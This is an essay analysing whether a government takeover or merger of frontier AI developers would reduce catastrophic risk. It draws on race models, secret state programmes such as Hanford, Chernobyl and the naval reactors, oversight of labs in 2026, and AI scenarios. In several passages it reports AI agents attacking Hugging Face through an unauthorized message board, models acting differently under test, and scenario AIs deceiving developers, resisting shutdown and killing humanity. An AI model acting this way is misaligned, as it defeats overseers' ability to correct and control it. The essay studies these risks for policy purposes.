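In the Armstrong model, the team with the highest score always wins, but in real research a weaker team may make the crucial discovery first. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) adds luck to a race between two states. A number called decisiveness measures how reliably a lead brings victory. A state that is 0.2 ahead after subtracting its safety spending has a 73% chance of winning when decisiveness is 5 and a 98% chance when it is 20.

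The race is usually safer when luck plays a large part in who wins, because a state has little reason to give up safety for a small increase in speed that barely changes its chance of winning. The danger grows as the route to the technology becomes clear and small leads start to decide the outcome. A merger that made China more hostile might therefore do less harm early in the race than near the end.

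Luck also changes the effect of secrecy. Armstrong and colleagues find that at maximum enmity, teams are safer if they know only their own capabilities than if they know everyone's. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that this holds only in very decisive races, where luck matters little. In their main example, with an enmity of 0.9, openness is safer whenever decisiveness is below about 6. States that learn they are far behind tend to stop racing, while states that only suspect they are behind may take desperate risks.

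The paper's example is the missile race of the 1950s. The Soviet Union exaggerated its missile production without proving its claims, and the US Air Force privately believed that the Soviets were far ahead. The United States responded by building missiles quickly. In 1961, American officials learned that the Soviet Union had four missiles, while the United States had 40. The case fits the model's account of a state that fears it is behind, but one case can't establish how often secrecy has this effect.

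The losers' precautions can matter too, since any advanced system might escape during testing and cause a disaster. When Emery-Xu and colleagues let the loser affect overall safety as well in their model, both states take less care. Each state's precautions slow it down as much as before but now provide only part of the protection.

This makes the merger look less attractive than in the original example, because a domestic merger leaves the foreign developer's carelessness in place. Suppose neither side knows its own or the other's capability, luck plays no part, and the winner and the loser affect safety equally. If enmity after the merger is 0.5, the risk is 25% instead of zero. If it is 1, the risk is 75% instead of 50%.

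The disaster itself might make everyone more careful. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that the race becomes safer, or at least no more dangerous, when states think a disaster would be worse. If an AI accident frightened American and Chinese leaders, both countries might therefore slow down even without a merger.

### A common speed limit instead of a merger

A rule that slows every developer can lower risk more than a merger. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models the period between an AI that can automate machine-learning engineering and one that surpasses human scientists in every field. In the model, each lab chooses how much of its computing power to use to make AI more capable. Reaching the more advanced AI early improves a lab's chance of winning a commercial prize, but a catastrophe at any lab destroys the prize for all of them.

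Gan starts from a scenario in which three racing labs take 18 months and have a 75% chance of catastrophe. Those figures are assumptions, taken from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Other arrangements then give the following results:

| Arrangement | Length of the period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Four or five racing labs | 15 months | 81% |
| Three racing labs | 18 months | 75% |
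| Two racing labs | 28 months | 53% |
| Common rule, at most 12 months' delay | 30 months | 47% |
| Common rule, no limit on delay | 69 months | 6% |

Reducing the number of labs from three to two lowers the risk by 22 percentage points, because each remaining lab has fewer rivals to win the prize from and bears more of the danger it creates. But a rule that delays all three labs by no more than a year lowers the risk slightly more than the merger does. If the rule can set the pace that is best for the labs as a group, the risk falls to 6%.

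A common rule works so well because it removes the commercial reward for speed. Gan measures danger as cumulative hazard, a running total in which a 75% chance of catastrophe corresponds to about 1.39. Each of three racing labs accepts another month of delay only if the delay cuts this total by at least 0.083. Under a common rule, labs accept the delay if it cuts the total by just 0.0025, because they are all delayed together and none loses its place.

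A single lab with no rivals would choose the same slow pace. In this model, a merger could therefore work as well as a common rule, but only if it included every serious competitor. Gan leaves out foreign rivals. If China kept racing, an American rule or merger would resemble restraint by one lab, which Gan finds achieves much less than a rule that binds everyone.

The size of these effects also depends on the assumptions. Labs in the model always spend 5% of their computing power on safety research, and the danger ends once the final level of AI arrives. If the period at full speed lasted less than about 13 months, no commercial reward for speed could explain the pace that Gan assumes. The model's ranking of a strict common rule above a partial merger is more useful than its exact percentages.

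Sharing research could also slow the labs. If every lab immediately published its discoveries about making AI more capable, no lab could get ahead, and all of them would slow to the pace set by the common rule. But real companies would keep some findings private, and foreign rivals could read whatever they published.

Separate companies can also learn from one another's mistakes. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, find that competition sometimes makes firms deploy AI too early, but that firms may wait to see how a rival's deployment turns out. In the Armstrong model, one team's precautions never help another, so the model leaves out both the chance to learn from rivals, which a merger would remove, and the safety knowledge a merger would pool.

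### Who runs the merged project

These models all leave out the quality of the people in charge, which would matter greatly after a takeover. In the Armstrong model, two teams that choose the same safety level face the same danger. But a government might lose experienced researchers and replace them with officials who misunderstand the system. If the merged project's best precautions still failed 20% of the time, there would be a 20% risk whenever it won, however slowly it worked. Better security or a stronger safety team could lower that risk.

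The models also count a technically safe victory as a success no matter who controls the AI. Because they cover only safety shortcuts, they can't be used to estimate how often such a victory would lead to a permanent dictatorship. Suppose the merger in the first example raises enmity to 0.8. The risk of disaster falls from 44% to 37.5%. But the merger would still make existential catastrophe more likely if more than one in nine of the safe outcomes after it led to a permanent dictatorship, and none would have done so without it.

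The race might continue even with only two competent projects left. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) study two firms that can keep improving their AI or stop for good, and note that the firms could also represent countries such as the United States and China. The danger ends only when both have stopped. If each sees immediately when the other stops, the race ends at a limited level of technology. If each learns of the other's stop very slowly, both may keep racing because stopping alone would gain them too little, and a disaster eventually becomes certain.

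Distrust can have the same effect. If each side thinks it too likely that the other will never stop, both race until disaster in every equilibrium. Faster monitoring usually helps, but when trust is moderate, it can give each side a reason to wait for proof that the other has stopped before stopping itself.

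## Safety, secrecy and outside scrutiny in state-run programmes

Governments have run several dangerous technologies in secret, with very different safety records. One led to the Chernobyl disaster, while the US Navy's reactors have had no known accident that harmed the public. Secrecy alone therefore doesn't determine how safe a state-run AI project would be. It seems to matter more whether everyone who runs the same kind of machine learns of its failures, and whether someone with no stake in the schedule can insist on repairs.

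### From the Manhattan Project to the Atomic Energy Commission

People who want a single AI project often compare it to the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs. The US Army took charge in 1942. General Leslie Groves, who led the project, divided the work among several sites and told most employees only what their own jobs required. Companies such as DuPont ran many of the plants under contract, so the project was closer to directed production than to nationalization.

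Groves's secrecy nearly caused a nuclear accident. At the uranium enrichment plant in Oak Ridge, Tennessee, a visiting physicist found workers storing uranium in ways that could have started a chain reaction. Richard Feynman recalls in his memoir *Surely You're Joking, Mr. Feynman!* (1985) that the Army had not told them what the material was for. They did not know that uranium mixed with water is dangerous in smaller amounts. Robert Oppenheimer, who ran the Los Alamos laboratory, sent Feynman to say that Los Alamos could not accept responsibility for the plant's safety unless the staff there learned the physics, and the Army relented.

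Scientists who knew the physics still had accidents. Two Los Alamos physicists, Harry Daghlian in 1945 and Louis Slotin in 1946, received fatal doses of radiation while experimenting with the same piece of plutonium.

In August 1946 President Truman signed the Atomic Energy Act, which moved nuclear weapons work from the Army to a civilian Atomic Energy Commission (AEC). The act gave the government a monopoly on producing and owning the material for bombs. It also made almost all information about nuclear weapons and reactor fuel secret by default until the commission released it. Congress set up a joint committee to supervise the commission.

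In 1954 Congress let private companies own reactors and told the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) to license them. But the commission also had to promote nuclear power, which conflicted with refusing licences. In 1965 it chose not to publish a study estimating that a severe reactor accident could kill about 45,000 people, and released it only in 1973. At public hearings that began in 1972, some of the commission's own experts expressed doubts about emergency cooling systems. Congress abolished the AEC in 1974 and made a separate Nuclear Regulatory Commission responsible for licensing civilian reactors.

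The US Atomic Energy Commission both promoted nuclear power and regulated its safety. The public learned of this conflict of interest partly because private utilities needed licenses, and licensing involved public hearings. The secret weapons plants had no such hearings, and the government kept regulating them itself after the 1974 reform split up the commission. Congress did not create an outside safety board for these plants until 1988, and that board can only make recommendations. A government AI project could have a similar conflict if one agency had to stay ahead of China and also decide whether its own models were safe.

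### What officials hid at Hanford

The Hanford site in Washington state made plutonium for American bombs. Between 1944 and 1947, its chimneys released nearly 685,000 curies of radioactive iodine without the knowledge of people living downwind. The figure comes from the *ACHRE Report* by the Advisory Committee on Human Radiation Experiments, which President Clinton set up in 1994.

A closed programme can improve when its leaders want it to. After the war, the Atomic Energy Commission made Hanford much safer while keeping it secret. An advisory panel decided that wartime risks were no longer acceptable, and the commission formed a group to study air pollution from its plants. Operators let the fuel cool for longer before processing it, which gave the radioactive iodine time to decay, and began to filter the gases. By 1949, daily iodine emissions were a thousandth of their wartime peak.

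On 3 December 1949 officials deliberately set these precautions aside. The Soviet Union had just tested its first atomic bomb, and the US Air Force wanted to practice detecting plutonium factories from the gases they release. For the exercise, known as the Green Run, Hanford processed fuel that had cooled for 16 days instead of the usual 90 to 100, and left the filters off. About 8,000 curies of radioactive iodine escaped. The weather was worse than planned for, so the gases lingered nearby for several days, and radioactivity on some vegetation reached 400 times the limit meant to protect livestock.

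The Advisory Committee on Human Radiation Experiments judged that the test's effects on public health were quite limited, but that was partly luck. In 1949 scientists did not yet know that people, especially children, take in radioactive iodine mainly through milk. One of the scientists involved later said that Herbert Parker, a manager at Hanford, would have objected strongly if he had known this. The test may also not have been very useful, since a 1952 AEC report on detecting plutonium factories mentions it only in a list of uses of a particular instrument.

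The government kept the Green Run, a deliberate release of radiation, secret until 1986. The public did not learn of twelve other such releases until an official report in December 1993, according to IPPNW (2023), a doctors' organization. In some cases officials had good reasons for secrecy. For example, the Soviet Union might have used measurements of pollution in the Columbia River to work out how much plutonium Hanford was making.

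But officials also used secrecy to avoid embarrassment. In 1946 a Hanford biologist posed as a government livestock specialist to measure radiation in farmers' animals without telling the farmers why. In Utah, the Army tested weapons designed to scatter radioactive material, and a safety adviser worried that uranium prospectors with Geiger counters would find the contamination. The physicist Mark Goodman, who studied these releases for the inquiry, found no sign of a national security reason for hiding the Utah tests. He also writes that the AEC gave its insurance branch a formal role in deciding what to declassify, to protect the commission and its officials from lawsuits.

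The inquiry into human radiation experiments concluded that the secrecy, and officials' later failure to be honest about it, had probably done more damage than the radiation, according to AIP's *Panel Releases Report on Human Radiation Experiments* (1995). Many people near Hanford stopped believing official statements about risk. In 2002 a federally funded study reported no link between people's estimated iodine doses and thyroid disease, and many of them did not believe that either. After an AI disaster, a government that had hidden earlier accidents would have the same trouble persuading people that a dangerous model was under control.

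American environmental law is much stricter than it was in 1949 and generally requires public notice before a radioactive release. But in 1995 the Advisory Committee on Human Radiation Experiments doubted that the law would prevent another secret release like the Green Run, because officials can classify the documents the public would need to see.

### What secrecy kept from Moscow

The Manhattan Project hid its progress from Germany, whose scientists were astonished to learn in August 1945 that the Americans had built a bomb, but it failed to keep its secrets from the Soviet Union. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos, gave Soviet intelligence a detailed description of the plutonium bomb in 1945, and a younger colleague, Theodore Hall, also passed on secrets. Harry Truman knew almost nothing about the project as vice president and received his first full briefing nearly two weeks after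 he became president. By then Soviet intelligence had been collecting reports on the Allies' bomb work for more than three years.

The first Soviet bomb, tested in August 1949, was a close copy of the American design. A month earlier, the Central Intelligence Agency had thought the Soviet Union would most likely have a bomb in 1953. David Holloway, in *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994), estimates that the Soviet Union could have built one by 1951 or 1952 without help from spies. On that estimate, perfect secrecy would have delayed the Soviet bomb by two or three years.

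A stolen AI model could help a rival faster than a stolen bomb design did. After Klaus Fuchs passed on the bomb design, the Soviet Union still needed four years to find uranium, build reactors and make plutonium. A state that stole model weights could run the model as soon as it had enough chips, so security matters more for AI than it did for the bomb. But the spies at Los Alamos had permission to work there, and hiding the project from Congress and the public did nothing to stop them.

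### The warnings before Chernobyl

Soviet nuclear power shows how dangerous it can be when operators don't learn what caused earlier accidents. On 30 November 1975 a fuel channel ruptured in a reactor at the Leningrad nuclear plant, releasing radioactivity. A government commission understood that the reactor's design was to blame. In this type of reactor, more steam in the core could speed up the nuclear reaction, which produced more heat and still more steam. But the official explanation was a manufacturing defect. *The Chernobyl Accident* (1992), a report by the International Atomic Energy Agency's safety advisers, concludes that the staff at Chernobyl did not know what had caused the Leningrad accident.

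Soviet officials did change the operating rules after 1975, including by requiring operators to keep the equivalent of at least 15 control rods, which absorb neutrons and slow the reaction, in the core. People are more likely to break a rule when they don't know what it protects them from. Anatoly Dyatlov, who supervised the test that destroyed the Chernobyl reactor, writes in Nuclear Engineering International that plant staff thought this rule was there to help them keep power evenly distributed. Dyatlov had an obvious interest in blaming the designers, but the IAEA's advisers also found that operators did not understand the main danger, which was that the feedback from steam could become violent with too few rods in the core.

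Engineers discovered a second flaw in 1983, during tests of new reactors at Ignalina in Lithuania and at Chernobyl. Each control rod had a graphite section below it. When an operator lowered a fully raised rod, the graphite pushed water out of the bottom of its channel. Water absorbs more neutrons than graphite, so the reaction there sped up for a few seconds. An emergency shutdown could therefore increase the reactor's power. This effect probably helped destroy a reactor at Chernobyl on 26 April 1986.

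The chief designer of Chernobyl's reactors told the other plants about the flaw in the control rods, so secrecy does not explain why nobody fixed it. He promised changes but never made them, and the plants did not adopt the precautions he recommended. Most people apparently thought the dangerous conditions would never occur. Soviet nuclear safety also suffered because one ministry designed the reactors, another operated them, and the regulator was too weak to overrule either. Less than seven weeks after the disaster, officials announced many of the design changes that engineers had already proposed.

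At an international meeting in August 1986, Soviet experts blamed the operators for the Chernobyl accident and did not mention the flaw in the reactor's control rods. The IAEA's advisers found this account plausible and largely repeated it in their first report. Soviet experts admitted the flaw a year later, after Western analysts had begun to suspect it, and the advisers published a corrected report in 1992. Outside scientists can work out a great deal about a closed programme, but its officials can mislead them for years if they depend on those officials for data.

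An open industry can also fail to pass on a warning. American utilities did so before the Three Mile Island accident, but a public commission identified the failure within months.

### The anthrax leak at Sverdlovsk

In April and May 1979 at least 66 people died of anthrax in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk, now Yekaterinburg. Officials blamed infected meat. Many Western governments suspected a leak from a military laboratory in the city, partly because the Soviet Union had signed a treaty in 1972 banning biological weapons and so had good reason to hide one.

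Matthew Meselson, an American biologist, had been asking to investigate for years and was able to work in the city in 1992. The KGB had confiscated the hospital records, so *The Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979* (Meselson, Guillemin and colleagues, 1994) relied on families, gravestones, pathologists' notes and a list of victims that the government had used to pay compensation. Most victims had lived or worked in a narrow strip that ran about four kilometers south from the laboratory. Animals died farther along the same line, up to 50 kilometers away. The wind had blown in that direction on 2 April, the probable date of the leak.

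PBS Frontline reports that Kanatjan Alibekov, a former senior official in the Soviet biological weapons program, said workers had forgotten to replace an exhaust filter and noticed the mistake soon afterwards. If he is right, someone in the laboratory could have warned the city's doctors within days. Instead, the doctors had to find the cause themselves, and they confirmed anthrax on 11 April.

An earlier warning might have saved many lives, because anthrax spores can stay in the lungs for weeks before they cause illness. In Meselson and colleagues' case list, at least 27 of the 66 dead fell ill after 11 April. Health workers gave antibiotics to patients' households and later vaccinated tens of thousands of people. But posters warned residents about meat, and officials had uninspected meat burned at highway checkpoints on the way into the city. If doctors had known the wind direction and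 the date of the leak, they could have offered antibiotics first to everyone in the strip downwind. The secrecy did not protect the military's own people either, since ten of the dead lived in the city's two military compounds.

The cover-up also misled foreign experts. Soviet doctors presented the meat explanation in the United States in 1988, and several of the Americans who later disproved it found it plausible at the time. An AI project's managers might mislead outside experts just as easily if they controlled all the records of an accident.

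### Why the US Navy's reactors have been safe

The US Navy's nuclear propulsion program is strong evidence that a secretive military program can be safe. At the end of 2025 it had reactors in 69 submarines, 12 aircraft carriers and three training ships (Mueller, Blackburn and Gellender, 2026, *Environmental Monitoring and Disposal of Radioactive Wastes from U.S. Naval Nuclear-Powered Ships*). The Navy's totals are 273 reactors and more than 7,700 reactor-years of operation, where one reactor-year is one reactor running for one year (The Canadian Record, *Texas Panhandle Native Retires as Navy Master Chief*).

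In every year since 1971, the Navy's ships and bases have together released less than 0.002 curies of long-lived gamma radioactivity within 12 miles of any shore. Mueller and colleagues work for the program, but they note that independent Environmental Protection Agency surveys of American harbors have agreed with the Navy's results. Two nuclear submarines, *Thresher* and *Scorpion*, sank in the 1960s, killing 228 people, but the most likely explanations do not involve a release of radiation.

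Even 7,700 reactor-years without a serious accident don't prove that the risk is tiny. A standard statistical rule divides three by the number of accident-free years to estimate the highest accident rate reasonably consistent with the record, which here is about one in 2,600 reactor-years. The Navy now runs about 96 reactors, counting two per carrier, so at that rate it would have a serious accident roughly every 27 years. The true rate may be far lower. A short safe record at an AI project would be even weaker evidence that the risk is small.

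Other military reactor programs have done much worse than the US Navy's. In January 1961 a small US Army reactor in Idaho exploded and killed its three operators after one of them raised the central control rod too far. That July, a reactor leak on the Soviet submarine K-19 killed eight sailors within weeks. In 1985 an explosion during refueling killed ten people at a Soviet naval yard. So neither military control nor secrecy explains the US Navy's safety record.

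The US naval reactor program's independence and continuity probably explain much of its safety record. Admiral Hyman Rickover led it for more than three decades, until 1982, and could refuse to accept work that he thought unsafe. His successors serve eight-year terms, so a new administration does not automatically replace them. The Department of Energy's *Powering the Navy* describes a joint organization of the department and the Navy that designs and develops the reactors and supports their operation. Rickover's organization was responsible for both the reactors' design and how crews ran them, whereas in the Soviet Union separate ministries could blame each other for an accident.

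Rickover also made individuals responsible. The American Nuclear Society's *Access anywhere, anytime* quotes him on responsibility: "You may share it with others, but your portion is not diminished." He personally interviewed candidates for officer posts, and his own representatives at shipyards and laboratories reported problems directly to headquarters. The crews also had a strong reason to care about safety, because they slept near the reactor.

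Other agencies have tried to learn from the Navy. NASA sent teams to study its submarine safety and reactor programs (NASA 2003). After the space shuttle *Columbia* broke up in February 2003, investigators criticized NASA for letting managers with a schedule to meet also decide whether a defect was acceptable. In a Department of Energy transcript, a speaker said the Navy had successfully given such decisions to separate technical experts. When NNSA, the agency responsible for US nuclear weapons, reviewed its own safety after *Columbia*, it left out the naval reactor program because that program already had a recognized record.

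Rickover's program was never fully closed to outsiders. Civilian nuclear experts with security clearances review new reactor designs, although the Navy does not need their approval. Congress's auditors inspect the program's facilities, and the Navy publishes its environmental monitoring every year. The Navy also has reason to keep public confidence, because its ships need access to foreign harbors. These checks have found problems. ExchangeMonitor's *Naval reactor office could save billions partnering with EM, but risk involved* (2026) reports that the program estimates it has $6.5 billion in environmental liabilities at four contaminated sites.

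An AI project could copy much of this, including long terms for its leaders, direct reports of problems to headquarters, and safety experts who can refuse a launch. The Navy's slow pace of technical change would be harder to copy. The Navy has kept the same basic type of reactor for most of its history, and engineers understand the physics well. Frontier models change much faster, and their developers cannot fully explain how any of them works. An AI system might also behave differently if it recognized a test, a problem that reactor inspectors don't face.

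The Navy's record also provides very little evidence about power concentration, because nobody can use a submarine reactor to spy on voters or replace disobedient officials. Inspectors of a government AI project would need to check whether the president was misusing the AI as well as whether it was safe, while reactor inspectors only have to check safety.

### How a warning gets lost

For a failure in one place to prevent an accident elsewhere, someone has to notice and report it, someone competent has to find the cause, and everyone with a similar system has to hear about it. Someone with authority then has to pay for a repair and make sure it gets done. The operators at Chernobyl never learned the lesson of the earlier accident at Leningrad, and although they were warned about the control rods, nobody fixed them. The US Navy keeps most of its reactor lessons secret from the public, but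 it can pass them to every crew because one organization is responsible for all its reactors.

Merging AI developers might help them learn from some safety failures, because a single project could show every team the full record of what went wrong. But this benefit would disappear if managers kept teams from sharing information, as Leslie Groves did on the Manhattan Project, or punished people who reported bad news. Private developers could also share reports of serious failures without merging, as American nuclear utilities do.

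Classification is most likely to do harm by reducing the number of independent people who look for flaws. Suppose, for illustration, that ten outside groups each have a 10% chance of finding a hidden defect in a model. If their chances are independent, the probability that at least one finds it is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. If secrecy leaves only two groups, each would need about a 41% chance to match that 65%. Two cleared teams with full access to the model might each reach 41%, because they could find many defects that outsiders would miss if they could only send it questions.

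Managers must also repair the defects that reviewers find. Suppose two cleared teams find a defect 70% of the time, slightly more often than the ten weaker groups, but managers repair only half of the defects reported privately. The chance of a repair is then 35%. If public embarrassment makes managers repair 80% of the defects that outsiders find, the chance with the ten weaker groups is about 52%. Giving cleared inspectors the power to stop a training run would remove much of this difference.

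Publicity can also do harm. A detailed report on how agents escaped could help criminals or a foreign state copy the method. Staff may also speak more honestly to a confidential investigator than to one whose notes will be published. The Advisory Committee on Human Radiation Experiments distinguished between hiding how or why the government is doing something and hiding that it is putting people at risk. Following this distinction, a government could announce that a model had escaped, list the systems it had reached and explain how to protect others, while keeping the model's design secret.

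### Who checks frontier developers in 2026

Outsiders now learn a fair amount about frontier developers, though mostly because the developers allow it. After its agents attacked Hugging Face in July, OpenAI let two outside groups investigate, METR and Redwood Research, and both published reports in August. METR, a research organization that measures what AI systems can do, studied the agents' behavior, reasoning and cooperation, and concluded that they had mainly been trying to learn how their test was scored. According to an essay in War on the Rocks, a national security publication, the agents sent one another more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorized message board.

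With this information, other developers can look for similar message boards among their own agents, and legislators can ask why OpenAI's monitoring missed one. Hugging Face, which did not need OpenAI's permission to speak, also told the public about the attack on 16 July, before OpenAI had traced it to its own agents. If agents inside a secret project attacked another part of the same project, there might be no independent victim to alert the public.

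Anthropic and OpenAI promised in September to let outside organizations' evaluators work inside their companies. An embedded evaluator could see a model during training and watch how employees use it, which someone testing the finished product cannot do. OpenAI had begun by late November, although Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, called its evaluators only "somewhat embedded". The arrangement's value depends partly on who pays the evaluators, whether they may publish without permission, and whether they can stay after criticizing the company. The evaluators currently can't order a developer to stop.

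Developers also publish system cards, documents that describe a model's abilities, its safety tests and some of its failures. OpenAI released one with GPT-6.2 in November. A company chooses which tests to describe, so a system card is weak evidence that a model is safe. But publication lets outsiders look for missing tests, compare one model with the next and try to reproduce the results. Customers and academics can do some of this checking by using the model.

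Whistleblowers can reveal what system cards leave out. Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned in September and warned publicly that AI could kill everyone. But until 2024, OpenAI threatened in its exit papers to take back shares that departing employees had already earned if they refused to promise not to criticize the company. It dropped the practice after a journalist exposed it. A California law that took effect in January 2026 protects some employees who report catastrophic risks and requires large developers to report critical safety incidents to the state.

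Even with these checks, private developers keep much secret. They rarely publish how they train their best models or what data they use, and they do not share the weights. Outsiders often learn about a model only when the company announces it, although employees may have used it for months. Security reports and many test results also stay private, sometimes for good reasons. Dario Amodei has proposed making developers assess the risks of using models internally, which implies that no federal law requires this today. A takeover would therefore reduce openness that is already limited.

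An essay in War on the Rocks emphasizes that the heads of frontier AI companies have no democratic mandate. Voters can remove a president, and Congress can impeach one, but neither can dismiss Sam Altman. State control could in principle make AI more accountable, but voters and legislators can judge a secret project only if someone tells them enough about it.

### What classification would end

The amount of outside scrutiny would depend greatly on the form of the takeover. If federal supervisors directed a private company that still sold its models, much of the present scrutiny could continue. If the government classified the newest models and the work on them, most public checks would end, though people with security clearances could still carry out some checks.

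| Source of scrutiny | After classification | What cleared people could still do |
|---|---|---|
| System cards | Few or no details about new models | Write full versions for inspectors and Congress |
| METR and Redwood Research | Would need clearances, and permission to publish | Investigate accidents and report in secret |
| Embedded evaluators | Those without clearances would leave | Continue, perhaps with better access |
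| Whistleblowers | Could go to prison for giving secrets to journalists | Go to an inspector general or congressional committees |
| Customers, academics and rival firms | No access to new models | Very little, unless officials invited them |

The government could give evaluators with security clearances full access to the models, protect their reports from theft and pay them without relying on the developers. These advantages would be of little use if the project's director could revoke the clearances, because evaluators who criticised the project would risk their careers. Congress could instead give the power to revoke clearances to an independent official and let evaluators appeal to a court.

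The government would also struggle to find experts with security clearances, because many AI researchers are not US citizens and vetting is slow. In the first months after a disaster, it might have to choose between admitting people it had barely checked and running the project with very few outside inspectors. It could prepare by clearing a group of evaluators before any disaster, including some from universities and non-profit organizations.

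Whistleblowers would also need stronger protection. Hastings-Woodhouse points out that existing law protects contractors' employees who warn of a "substantial and specific danger", which may be hard to demonstrate for an AI system that has not yet harmed anyone. She suggests protecting anyone who reasonably believes that a disclosure would make a catastrophe less likely. Her plan would also require technical teams to report to the project's leaders at regular intervals, after each large increase in computing power, and whenever a model showed any of a list of dangerous abilities. A whistleblower could then point to a missing report instead of proving that a disaster was coming.

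Private reports to Congress can fail too, because the few committee members who receive them may lack the time or expertise to understand them and can't discuss them with outside scientists. Congress could let an independent inspector publish a short notice of any serious loss of control within a few days, without the project's consent. The notice could leave out technical details. This power would keep an AI project's managers from controlling both its secrets and the public announcements, as Soviet officials did with the Sverdlovsk laboratory when they wrongly warned residents about meat.

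## War games and written scenarios

People have played out government takeovers of AI developers in war games and described them in written scenarios. In the best-known examples, the government usually steps in because it fears losing a race with China, and rarely because an accident has killed people. They are therefore more useful for studying how a takeover might unfold than whether a disaster would cause one.

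### State control before the alarm

The most detailed scenario is *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a month-by-month story published in April 2025. Its five authors include Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee, and Eli Lifland, a forecaster with a strong record. They drew on about 25 tabletop exercises, in which people play the main decision-makers, and on comments from more than 100 readers. They wrote one period at a time until they reached an ending, then discarded the draft and started again.

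The story follows OpenBrain, a fictional American company whose rivals are three to nine months behind. China is the first to start nationalizing AI research, in mid-2026, because its leader worries about falling behind. Over the next year, the best Chinese researchers join a collective led by one company, DeepCent. The collective's security is good enough to withstand American cyberattacks, but it has too few chips, so it still works at only half OpenBrain's pace.

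In February 2027 a White House staffer gives the president a memo with options up to full nationalization. His advisers from the tech industry say that nationalization would ruin a successful company, so he only adds security rules to OpenBrain's military contract. Chinese spies then steal the company's best model. The White House adds military and intelligence staff to OpenBrain's security team, and soon everyone who works on the models needs a security clearance. Some foreigners and people with suspect political views lose their roles or their jobs. So do employees who sympathize with AI safety, because they might become whistleblowers.

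Most discussions of nationalization leave out a sequence in which the government tightens its control to keep out spies, which also removes the people most likely to warn it about the model. If a disaster happened a few months later, officials would already be inside the company but would have fewer people to tell them what had gone wrong.

By August 2027, AI systems do most of OpenBrain's research, and the White House plans for what to do if China catches up. One plan is to use the Defense Production Act to take data centers from the trailing American companies and give them to OpenBrain, which would raise OpenBrain's share of the world's AI computing power from 20% to 50%, compared with DeepCent's 10%. A much smaller group of officials plans for an AI that escapes human control.

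### One leak, two endings

In September, OpenBrain's researchers find signs that their newest system, Agent-4, is deceiving them. Someone leaks this to the press in October, and the public is furious. In response, the government sets up a committee of officials and company leaders to supervise OpenBrain. The committee has to decide whether to keep using Agent-4, although the evidence against it is inconclusive and China is only about two months behind.

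In the "race" ending, the committee keeps Agent-4 running after some quick fixes. Agent-4 then designs a successor that serves Agent-4's aims, and the government comes to rely on it. In 2030, the AI kills almost everyone with biological weapons.

In the "slowdown" ending, the committee restricts Agent-4 and brings in outside safety researchers, who help prove that it has been working against the company. OpenBrain shuts Agent-4 down and builds replacements that reason in plain English, so people can check their thinking. To protect the American lead in the meantime, the president carries out the August plan and moves most of the trailing companies' chips to OpenBrain. The safer systems eventually become superintelligent, and the United States makes a deal with China that avoids war.

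The same committee supervises the same company in both endings, so government oversight can't explain why one ends in extinction and the other doesn't. The better ending depends on how the committee votes, on help from outsiders, and on researchers solving a technical problem within months. Consolidation gives the researchers time by raising OpenBrain's computing power from twice DeepCent's to five times. Without it, China might have overtaken the United States during the slowdown.

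The order of events matters too. If the president had carried out his plan in August, he would have given half the world's AI computing power to a company about to build a deceptive model. In the slowdown ending, he moves the chips only after the committee has voted to slow down. A real government focused mainly on China could easily merge the companies before investigating.

The good ending also leaves a small committee in charge of superintelligence. Its members are tempted by that power, but none of them becomes a dictator. Hadshar and Davidson, whose main objection to a single project is that it would concentrate power, would be unlikely to assume this. Kokotajlo and colleagues say this ending was harder to write because they were trying to reach a good outcome from a difficult starting point. They also say they don't endorse many of the actions in it. So although they could imagine a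 merger that worked, the ending gives little reason to expect one.

### What the scenario's authors have said since

In a November 2025 note, Kokotajlo and colleagues tried to correct the impression that they had been certain about 2027. They explain that when they wrote the scenario, they thought 2027 was the single most likely year for AGI, but their median estimates were somewhat later. In July 2025, they had already pushed back their median date for an AI that can replace the best human programmers by a year and a half.

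*What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (AI Futures Project, 2026) also gives the leading company a smaller lead than the group's earlier scenario, *AI 2027*. It notes that several companies were competing closely for the lead at the start of 2026, so it gives OpenBrain two rivals that are only a month behind. This looks closer to the situation in December 2026, with Anthropic and OpenAI level on Epoch AI's index and Google close to them.

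With rivals that close, another developer could take the lead within weeks if the committee made OpenBrain slow down, so the government would have to restrain at least three companies at once. It would also be harder to justify taking the "trailing" companies' chips. Another change in the new story is that Agent-4 does not accept being shut down, so a government that merged several developers at that stage might have to defend itself against the models it was trying to control.

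China has not followed the *AI 2027* scenario either. In the scenario, it starts to nationalize AI research in mid-2026, but in December 2026 Moonshot AI, Z.AI and Alibaba were still separate companies, and the government was relying on softer controls.

In July 2026 the AI Futures Project proposed a plan that, according to Axios' *First look* (2026), would delay superintelligence until 2040 by slowing research, forcing developers to be more transparent, and spreading power across more companies and countries. That is almost the opposite of moving most of the country's chips to one company. Lawfare, which interviewed Kokotajlo on its podcast, calls the method "scenario scrutiny", which means testing a policy by writing out in detail how it would work. *AI 2027* was a prediction and the new plan is a recommendation, so they don't contradict each other. But the AI Futures Project, which wrote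 the best-known story of a successful merger, evidently prefers a different policy.

### What players do in Intelligence Rising

A game can produce many different stories from the same starting point. In *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics*, Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues (2024) draw lessons from 43 sessions of a game called Intelligence Rising, which they ran between September 2020 and July 2024. Sessions usually had 8 to 12 players, split into four teams representing two governments, such as the United States and China, and two technology companies. Each turn, the teams chose policies and decided what AI research to do, and a facilitator decided the results, often by rolling dice. At least 39 sessions included players with expertise in AI or its governance.

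Governments raced each other directly in "a large minority" of the games (the paper gives no exact count). This often required nationalization, a term the paper uses to include partnerships between governments and companies. Complete nationalization happened mostly in China, where the government and companies often behaved like a single team from the start.

American teams usually settled for a partnership with an AI company late in the game, when the most advanced AI was close to being built. The company typically kept the final say over whether to deploy that AI, and the government provided military protection. Players very rarely used the Defense Production Act.

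The facilitators believe that nationalization, especially when combined with an international agreement between governments, gave players the best chance of a good outcome because it solved many coordination problems. But agreements often collapsed because someone cheated. In quite a few games, the side losing the race attacked the side that was ahead, and in a few, players used nuclear weapons.

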